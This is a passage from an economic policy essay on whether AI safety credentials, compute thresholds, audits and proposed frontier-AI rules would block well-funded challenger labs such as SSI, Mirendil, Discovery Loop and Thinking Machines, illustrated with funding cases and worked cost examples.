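xAI also lost no important benefit because of its record. The Pentagon gave it one of the $200 million awards within a week of the antisemitic posts, and Nvidia kept selling it chips. Investors had no reason to subtract lost sales from their forecasts, so nobody knows how they would have reacted if the posts had made xAI ineligible for government work.

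SpaceX has since joined safety coalitions. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others formed an alliance in July 2026, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, to build and share open-source tools for AI safety. SpaceX has also taken xAI's place in the White House accord. Both memberships came after xAI had raised its tens of billions, so they cannot explain that funding.

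### Safe Superintelligence: a safety mission without a product

SSI has the opposite reputation. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so. Within three months it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Dina (2026) reported that it still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when it was valued at $32 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its staff at just over 50, which makes the valuation about $600 million per employee.

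SSI had released no model for outsiders to test, so investors had no credential to rely on, though they may have liked the safety mission. According to 凤凰网, The Wall Street Journal attributed the company's valuation to its outstanding reputation.

Nvidia invested in SSI more for its research than for safety. NVIDIA (2026) announced the deal after what it called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded work. Jensen Huang praised Sutskever's breakthroughs, beginning with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up, and SSI expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The announcement described the research as a route to "robustly aligned" AI but mentioned no outside check of that claim.

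Nvidia's inspection may have reassured other investors more than an audit would have. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, a monitor must have a large stake of its own, and Nvidia reportedly invested $5 billion. But Nvidia might have invested even if it had doubts, because the deal also won it a customer from a competitor. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

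SSI's freedom from commercial pressure may not last. Globes reported in August that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Once SSI has something to sell, investors will have to ask who is allowed to buy it, a question they can ignore while the company does only research.

### What other investors said they were buying

Mirendil launched on 24 June 2026 with $200 million, at a valuation of around $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Its team of 20 came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so investors valued the company at about $50 million per person. In November it raised another $1 billion, reportedly at five times the earlier valuation. It had disclosed no revenue, and Rojas considers its coding model, trained for under $10 million, the main public justification for the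 new round.

Kleiner Perkins, which helped lead both rounds, attributed its first investment to the founders' earlier work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the firm saw a team that could build models and use them to speed up the experiments behind the next ones. Mirendil announced the November round as a way to make frontier AI research accessible to every scientist and engineer. The announcement mentioned neither safety nor government approval.

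Discovery Loop took a similar approach when it announced its $1.2 billion seed round in December. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) concentrated on the people and their pace of work. The company had 43 staff, including three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing. They had already run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. Jeff Dean estimated that each person was at least ten times as productive as the team had seen elsewhere. Some companies had received early results, but Dean named no paying customer.

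Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a status that commits it to a purpose but involves no safety test. Its more than 200 individual investors include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could escape human control. Dean listed Hinton among scientists and builders whom the team admired and did not use his name to reassure people who worry about safety, although it might have that effect.

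Investors backed Reflection AI as an American competitor to Chinese AI companies. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open-weight alternative to models such as DeepSeek's. The company's valuation rose from about $545 million to $8 billion in seven months, before it had released a frontier model. The founders' promise to evaluate their models before release was not yet a safety credential. Laskin expected governments to be among the customers, so an investor might well have asked about eligibility for public contracts.

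Flapping Airplanes, a company outside the table, raised $1 billion in October 2026 for an idea about training models with less data. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its valuation quadrupled in nine months. The company had no product or revenue. Co-founder Asher Spector argued that demand for AI would outgrow the supply of chips and data, so the company that got the most out of both would do best. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) concludes that investors in such companies are paying for particular researchers and a technical thesis.

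These statements are advertising, so what they leave out is only weak evidence. An investor might have spent weeks asking about security, export law and safety testing without mentioning it publicly. But the announcements do suggest that founders did not consider a credential a selling point, since they mention prizes, coffee meetings and job applications but no credential.

Mirendil and Discovery Loop may also face more scrutiny later than most software companies. Both want AI agents to take over AI research, an ability that leading developers' safety frameworks treat as a potential danger. Investors who expected strict rules on such research would have had reason to worry about these two companies, but both had little trouble raising money.

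### When fundraising failed

Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest recent case of investors refusing a well-known entrant. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. By June it had raised nearly $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Late that year it sought a valuation of $50 billion or more but did not get it.

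Investors who had already backed Thinking Machines were unwilling to pay four times as much as before, partly because the team had shrunk, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026). Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026.

By September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half the money. By then it had begun to earn revenue, released its first large model, Inkling, and agreed a chip deal with Nvidia. It published safety information with Inkling, but a developer's report on its own model is not independent proof. The talks had produced no signed deal by September, and the company was still preparing the round in November, according to Стаценко,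 in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

Earlier start-ups gave up trying to compete alone. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of a promising AI company and paid to license its technology, leaving the company without its founders.

Inflection AI is the most informative of these, because it had more official recognition than any company in the table had when it raised its first billion. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and a month later it joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other developers in agreeing to voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million. The White House commitments had not helped Inflection remain a challenger, but there was little reason to expect them to, since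 they brought no exclusive contracts or chips.

Adept, which built AI agents, had raised about $415 million when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues in June 2024. Adept said its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for its own models. Two months later, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI then relied more on other developers' models. In October 2024, a lawsuit over a teenager's death drew wide attention to Character.AI's safety practices, but this came too late to explain the deal.

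The cost of training models explains these three cases better than safety credentials do, which supports the view that computing is the main obstacle. The cases also suggest one reason investors fund new companies so readily, which is that a leading company may still buy a team that fails to catch up.

Suppose investors can put $1 billion into a challenger with a 20 percent chance of being worth $4 billion. If failure leaves them with nothing, the investment is worth $800 million on average, and they should decline. If an incumbent would pay $650 million for the failed team, the investment is worth $1.32 billion. If the company also cannot get a credential, reducing the value of success to $3 billion, the investment is still worth $1.12 billion, so investors go ahead.

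In this example, the possibility of a sale to an incumbent hides the effect of exclusion. The missing credential costs the investors $200 million but does not change their decision. It also doesn't lower the price of the failed team, since an incumbent can sell the team's next model under its own credentials. The investors recover most of their money even though the market gains no new frontier developer.

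The leaders are still interested in such purchases. For example, SSI reportedly turned down a takeover offer from Meta, and its chief executive, Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

### The missing companies

The table includes only companies that raised money, and counts of similar companies have the same limitation. Nobody seems to have counted the teams that sought funding and did not get it. Rojas cites a June 2026 analysis that found more than 40 new research companies with over $40 billion between them, and a narrower count of 29 companies with $23 billion. Less than 35 percent of the companies in one study had anything to sell.

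Suppose 100 start-ups each seek a billion dollars, and 20 of them have a safety credential. Investors fund 30 percent of those with a credential and 10 percent of those without, so six companies with a credential and eight without are funded. Most of the funded companies have no credential, even though having one tripled a company's chances.

Six well-funded companies are enough to refute the claim that no investor will fund a challenger without a credential. But they can't show that a credential would have made no difference to the 86 companies that failed, and an observer would have to know about those companies to notice the effect.

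The real cases are even less informative than this example, because hardly any start-up could have had a meaningful credential. An auditor can examine how a young company manages its work but can't test a model the company hasn't built. Thinking Machines released Inkling a year after its seed round, and SSI had released nothing after two years. If almost no applicants have a credential, almost all the funded ones will lack one, whether or not investors value credentials.

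### The pattern that would support the other side

If safety-linked benefits decided which challengers got funded, we would expect a company with a safety credential to raise money sooner, or at a better price, than a similar company without one. Its valuation should rise when it gets the credential and fall if it loses it. We would also expect some investors to require a credential, and some start-ups to fail because they could not get one.

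None of this appears in the cases here. Inflection joined the White House commitments and lost its independence eight months later. xAI's valuation rose during a series of safety scandals. Thinking Machines' known setback came from departures, and Adept said it changed course because of the burden of fundraising.

Mirendil's reported valuation was the same before and after six incumbents formed a safety coalition without it. In September 2026, Mirendil was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $5 billion valuation. The incumbents signed the White House accord on 29 September, and Mirendil closed its round in November at a reported $5 billion. The comparison is rough, but investors might have demanded a lower price if they had expected signers to receive important advantages.

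Discovery Loop's round also held up. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that the company was in talks in August to raise about $1 billion. It raised $1.2 billion, and Dean said investors had wanted to put in more than the company accepted. However, investors may have settled most of the terms of both deals before the accord, and prices might have risen further without it.

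The larger problem with this test is that neither the accord nor any American rule had yet reserved an important benefit for developers with a credential, so a company lost almost nothing by going without one. The lack of a pattern linking credentials to funding is strong evidence against the claim that credentials already decide who gets funded, but it gives little basis for predicting what would happen if a credential controlled access to a quarter of a company's customers.

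### Founders' reputations

Senior people from established AI companies helped start all six companies in the table. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and xAI's first researchers included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of the other five had at least one founder who had held a senior post at OpenAI or Google. Investors may have treated this experience as a credential.

Such experience is a good signal in Spence's sense because an unskilled person would find it very hard to get. Dean spent decades at Google building systems that thousands of engineers came to rely on. A start-up that buys a $235,000 set of safety tests shows only that it could afford them and that its model passed.

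Some founders are known partly for safety work. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor worried about a serious accident might trust Schulman's judgement more than a certificate, though that trust would disappear if he left.

But a reputation can replace only part of what a credential does. Investors can take it as evidence that a team can build a good model, but it doesn't make the model eligible for a contract reserved for models that have passed a government evaluation. If such contracts became important, Dean would need the evaluation as much as an unknown founder would, but would probably have less trouble getting it, with $1.2 billion to spend and many former colleagues who have been through the process.

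The six companies provide no evidence about founders who haven't worked for a famous employer. An inexpensive, respected test might help such a founder get a first meeting with investors, but a slow or poorly defined one would be a further disadvantage against competitors whom investors already know. Incumbents also have some control over who can build a reputation, because they choose whom to hire and which projects those people lead.

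### Why later rounds may be different

A billion dollars is enough to start a research company but not to match the leaders. Discovery Loop's entire funding round would cover about seven weeks of Anthropic's research computing at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Discovery Loop's investors can decide later whether to fund a much larger attempt.

Thinking Machines is closer to that decision. Under a partnership agreed with Nvidia in March 2026, it will deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. According to The Next Web (2026), Huang has said that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. At that price, the $6 billion under discussion would cover 12 percent of the cost. Thinking Machines will need lenders, landlords or more investors for the rest, and they will want to know where the revenue is coming from.

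Reports put that revenue between $100 million and several hundred million dollars a year. Most of it comes from Tinker, a service for training and adapting open models. A $40 billion valuation is therefore roughly 80 to 400 times annual revenue, as The Next Web points out. Nearly all of the value depends on customers the company does not have yet. Those it hopes to win may include banks, hospitals and government contractors.

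The amount investors could lose from exclusion grows with each funding round. Suppose a quarter of a company's expected customers will buy only from developers with a credential, and the company loses a quarter of its value if it can't get one. At Mirendil's first valuation of $1 billion, its investors would have lost $250 million. At a valuation of $40 billion, investors in Thinking Machines would lose $10 billion, nearly twice what the company is trying to raise.

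Only xAI has raised anything like the sums needed to match the leaders. It did so with Musk's money and contacts, and before any important benefit depended on a safety credential. The other five have not yet had to persuade investors to pay for computing on that scale.

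## When would safety requirements become a serious barrier?

Safety requirements would become a serious barrier if they applied to companies far smaller than the leaders, or if someone could delay a challenger's model for months. The state laws in California and New York largely avoid both problems. Several proposals from 2026 go further, and their effect on challengers depends on how they distinguish frontier developers from everyone else.

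### Thresholds based on revenue

According to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare smaller developers by applying their provisions only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also has a compute threshold, which means its rules apply only above a set number of training operations (10^26 FLOP). Developers above that threshold but with less revenue have lighter duties. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing, so it would escape most of the law however capable its model was.

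A company with $500 million in annual revenue can usually afford to comply, since even Alexander's figure of $25 million would be only 5 percent of that revenue. However, a company just below the threshold can incur the whole cost by making one more sale. If it keeps half of each extra dollar after serving its customers, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover $25 million in testing costs. It might delay some sales for a few months to stay below the threshold, but hardly any investor would turn down a company because it might one day cross it.

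Andreessen Horowitz argues that some start-ups reach the threshold too early. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the firm's investing partner Guido Appenzeller and policy head Matt Perault mention a company with few employees that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months. They say it would have the same duties as Google or Meta under California's law. Appenzeller says a single impact report would be a major distraction for start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science.

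A fast-growing company's annualised revenue exceeds what it has actually earned. If the company's sales grew steadily from zero, it had earned only about $310 million in those 15 months. But by the end it would have been earning more than $40 million a month, enough to hire a compliance team. Its problem would be finding the right people quickly, and that would be temporary. a16z invests in such companies and wants few rules for them, but it too prefers to measure size by revenue rather than computing, because a company with a successful product can probably pay for lawyers.

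Frazier adds, without giving figures, that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions free them from compliance costs. One plausible reason is that a large customer may ask an exempt supplier for the same documents it gets from OpenAI.

### What 10^25 operations cost

A rule based only on computing can reach much smaller companies. The lowest threshold in the current American debate is 10^25 operations. Its cost follows from the method that Denain and Wu used for final training runs:

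*cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours cost roughly $14 million. A company could finish the run in 90 days with about 3,200 chips.

The assumed speed is reasonable for Nvidia's H100. a16z puts that chip at about four quadrillion operations a second, ten times the assumed speed, but this is its peak with very low-precision numbers. With the higher-precision numbers common in training, the peak is about a quarter of that, and real runs achieve only part of it. Denain and Wu's assumptions for the similar H800 gave about 11 million chip-hours, and they considered prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Together, these figures give a range of about $10 million to $33 million.

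Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more per hour. If a chip were 2.5 times as fast and rented for $4 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of chip, at least while faster chips cost more to rent.

| Compute threshold | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Wilson's $235,000 as a share | Alexander's $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
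| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 1.7% | 180% |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 0.17% | 18% |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 0.017% | 1.8% |

The last row is higher than Epoch's estimates for the most expensive runs so far, probably in large part because it assumes rented chips.

The argument that computing costs far more than safety depends on the company being in the bottom row or beyond. A rule that starts at 10^25 operations also covers companies in the top row. At the same speed and price, Mirendil's budget of less than $10 million would have bought at most about 7 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. It is now training two larger models. MiniMax, which spent about $32 million on final runs in a year, could have crossed the threshold with a single model.

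A fixed number of operations also gets cheaper to reach over time. If the cost of computing fell by 28 percent a year, which is how fast Cottier and colleagues estimated that chips lose value, a run of 10^25 operations would cost less than $3 million in five years. Appenzeller calls any fixed number in a law "a time bomb" and expects a single chip to reach it eventually. On a16z's figures, the fastest chips became a thousand times faster in ten years. An H100 at its peak speed would need 79 years for 10^25 operations. If the next decade brought the same progress, which may not happen, a single chip would need 29 days.

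Appenzeller also objects that many start-ups adapt an open-weight model to a field such as law instead of training one from scratch, and they may not know how much computing went into the original. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 operations and the start-up adds 2 × 10^24. If the rule counts both, the start-up crosses the threshold after spending about $3 million of its own. If the rule counts only new training, a large developer could avoid it by starting from someone else's model. Legislators could reduce the problem by counting the original only when the start-up's own training was also substantial.

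### Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft bill

A public dispute over the low threshold began in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

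Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Dario Amodei published a new plan for regulating frontier AI. Sacks said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* describes this as a concern about independent developers as well as small firms.

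A threshold of 10^25 operations is a poor definition of the frontier, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a financial test. It would cover a model only if the model took more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the company's draft bill as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

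If the bill keeps both conditions, a team that spends $14 million on a model and has little revenue is exempt. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) counts only five companies that now meet the framework's conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 still warns that latecomers will have to buy an outrageously expensive "ticket", but with these thresholds a challenger would start paying only after it had begun to spend or earn on a large scale.

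Sacks's objection is stronger where he says "eventually". Once 10^25 operations costs a few million dollars, the compute condition will exclude almost nobody, and coverage will depend on the other two conditions. An established software company with $500 million of AI-related sales could then fall under frontier rules because it trained a modest model. The rules would still not cover the many companies that only use other developers' models, so "most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated. If Congress allowed it, an agency could answer most of this objection by raising the compute threshold every year or two.

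### Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking

Safety advocates attacked the same bill because they thought it demanded too little. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

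If Bullock is right, the cost of admission would be low, even for a challenger, but the audit would be a weak signal to investors. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators. Their audits should be more informative but could also be scarce. Suppose ten licensed evaluators can each take four clients, and the leading developers book half of the places for several years. A new company would have to compete for the other 20, and the leading developers would already have a working relationship with the best evaluators.

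The draft would also make it hard to block a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim criticises the bill for telling the court to decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer.

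These limits worry people who want the government to act quickly, but they would protect a challenger from an arbitrary refusal. A small company might still struggle to pay for the court case. Cimino replied that the bar for using the power can't be so high that the government never uses it. Anthropic promised to revise the bill's draft wording, which would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One national rule would save a start-up from preparing similar documents for several states, but it would lose that advantage if states kept adding requirements.

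### Amodei's November plan and Hassabis's standards body

The plan Amodei published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would impose much heavier requirements than the draft. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls part of it "close to a license to train" in the newsletter article *AI*. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police their own industry under government oversight. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

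| Proposal | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|
| Amodei: assess the risks of internal models | Frontier developers, including those with nothing on sale |
| Amodei: government power to block training | Any developer whose model is too capable for its safeguards |
| Amodei: resident evaluators | Frontier developers, with the most disruption in small teams |
| Amodei: a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | The leaders, if the rule measures strength against the best existing models |
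| Hassabis: a standards body | The developers that fund it, and any company waiting for its approval |

The power to block training would worry investors more than any audit fee. Amodei would let the government stop training runs as well as releases. He wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. If a challenger rented 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each and had no other use for them, a 60-day halt would cost it about $58 million in rent. If its plan depended on that one model, it would also have nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas an incumbent could keep selling its previous model.

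Amodei would decide when to block a model based on its capabilities rather than the amount of computing used to train it. In September he had also suggested limiting the computing that companies use to improve their models, but he now thinks capability thresholds give developers a better reason to make models safer. Capability thresholds avoid the problem of 10^25 operations becoming cheap, but they have a similar problem because reaching a given capability also becomes cheaper.

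Suppose the government requires strong safeguards for any model that can help design a virus. A leading developer trains such a model for $500 million and develops the safeguards for $50 million, 10 percent of the training cost. Two years later, a specialist trains a model with the same ability for $20 million. If it also has to spend $50 million developing its own safeguards, they cost 2.5 times as much as the training. Exempting the specialist would defeat the purpose of the rule, because its model is just as dangerous. But the specialist's burden would fall sharply if leading developers had to publish or license safeguards that worked.

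Resident evaluators would cost less money but take up more of a small company's attention. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Six evaluators earning $400,000 each, about what Anthropic has advertised for entry-level jobs, would cost $2.4 million a year, or 0.24 percent of a $1 billion funding round. But Discovery Loop has only 43 staff, so it would have one evaluator for about every seven employees, and each evaluator would need access and explanations. Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50 staff and guards its research closely, might object to the access more than the salaries.

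A standards body could divide its costs equally among its members or in proportion to their revenue. Suppose it spends $200 million a year and has ten members. With equal shares, each owes $20 million. With proportional shares, a company that earns $500 million in an industry that earns $200 billion owes only $500,000. The second method would make the fee trivial for a challenger, but the largest companies would pay most of the bill, which might give them a claim to most of the influence.

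That influence could matter more than the fee. If every frontier model needed the body's approval, a challenger would depend on an organisation that its competitors paid for. Government oversight and the right to appeal to someone outside the industry would help. The body would also need enough staff. Sacks warned in August that an approval system would "create long queues", according to Fortune (2026). If a body could review twelve models a year, one at a time, and developers submitted fifteen, the wait would grow by three months every year.

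Fortune replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow many rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs little to open and needs only a few hundred regular customers. Frontier AI already has room for only a few companies, so losing one challenger would matter more.

### Why a wait for the leaders would help followers

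One part of Amodei's plan would slow down the leaders themselves. AI models increasingly help build their successors, and he wants a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model for this. Anthropic already has a similar 14-day wait, according to Parekh.

Suppose a leader takes 180 days to build each generation of models, and a follower two generations behind takes 200 days. After 720 days, the leader has built four more generations and the follower 3.6, so the gap has grown to 2.4 generations. Now suppose the leader must wait 60 days between generations. It builds only three in the same time, so the gap shrinks from 2 generations to 1.4 without the follower spending any more on chips.

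The leader would probably lose less than 60 days each time, because its staff could keep working with the previous model. If the leader lost only 30 days per generation, the gap would be about 1.8 after 720 days, still smaller than at the start. The follower might also slow down a little, since it would have fewer of the leader's discoveries to copy.

A wait would be expensive for a leader that wanted to stay ahead, but the leader could still sell its new model. Its loss would therefore come mainly from slower research, whereas the earlier entrant's loss came from a 30-day review that delayed its release.

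The advantage to followers depends on what "much stronger" means. If the rule compares a model with the best in the world, a follower can use each new model immediately until it reaches the frontier. If the rule compares a model with the same developer's previous one, a follower must also wait whenever its new model is much stronger than its last. That version could hurt Mirendil and Discovery Loop, whose automated research would depend on using each improved model quickly.

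A challenger that wanted to overtake the leaders would eventually have to wait too. For investors, the rule would therefore make it easier for a challenger to catch up but harder for it to extend a lead later. The rule would also help Chinese developers catch up unless China imposed a similar wait, which is one reason Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China.

An industry-wide slowdown, which Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to organise, could have the opposite effect. If everyone stopped for six months, the leaders would go on earning revenue from their existing models, while a start-up that spent $500 million a year and had no product could use up $250 million, less whatever it saved by renting fewer chips. The leaders would also still be ahead when everyone resumed. A slowdown would hurt challengers much less if it applied only above a certain level of ability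 and let companies below that level continue.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to this on the day Amodei's plan came out. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, raised only as safeguards are shown to work. If the leading companies stopped at such a limit, followers could catch up completely, and reaching the frontier would become cheaper while the limit held. But Parekh points out that the proposal includes no government role or means of enforcement.

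### Whether the leaders would gain from their own rules

Many critics don't trust rules that leading developers write. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that he consistently supports regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, because it would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is a version of raising rivals' costs, because a new company would have to build the teams and procedures that Anthropic already has.

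Karpf also doubts that resident evaluators would be independent. He expects the industry to capture them unless a government requires them and can impose heavy fines. If developers pay them well, they depend on the companies they check, and if someone else pays them a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will apply for jobs at those companies. Evaluators could also come to regard the leaders' methods as the only correct ones, which would hurt challengers. A company with an unusual way of training models might then fail a check that a more open-minded evaluator would have let it pass.

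Amodei had answered the general charge in August, when he replied to the investor Gavin Baker on X that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier California bill whose lower threshold Anthropic had opposed. He also supported stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and wanted any slowdown in progress to apply only to the very best models. In his view, AI concentrates power mainly because better models need more computing, whatever the government does.

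The published proposals support much of this reply. Anthropic's framework exempts small developers, and making the leading developers wait would hurt Anthropic more than almost any other company, so hardly any company would choose this as a way to exclude competitors. The reply is less convincing for capability thresholds, which would eventually apply to followers, and for resident evaluators, which Anthropic chose to accept before proposing them for others.

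Karpf and Amodei may both be right, because they are talking about different companies. A rule that exempts small developers can help a follower while burdening a company that has just outgrown the exemption. Thinking Machines, which plans to use a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, would probably pass $1 billion in annual research spending long before it had Anthropic's revenue or compliance staff. A phase-in would help such a company, for instance by requiring a published safety framework in the first year above the threshold and resident evaluators only in the third.

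### When an exemption does not help

Exempting a small company from a safety requirement doesn't give it a safety credential. If a hospital or a federal agency bought only models that had passed a government test, a small developer that used its exemption to skip the test would save the cost of testing but couldn't sell to that buyer.

Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue is exempt from a test that costs $235,000. A customer who would spend $10 million a year asks for the result. The start-up is willing to pay for the test, but the agency that runs it must by law test the leading companies' models first and cannot get to the start-up's for nine months. By then, the start-up would have lost $7.5 million in sales, about 32 times the price of the test.

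The exemption would do little harm if small developers could volunteer for the same test and get results as quickly as the leading developers do. An agency could reserve some testing slots for them and set fees according to revenue. It could also accept a cheaper test for models far below the frontier, as long as customers who required a credential accepted the result.
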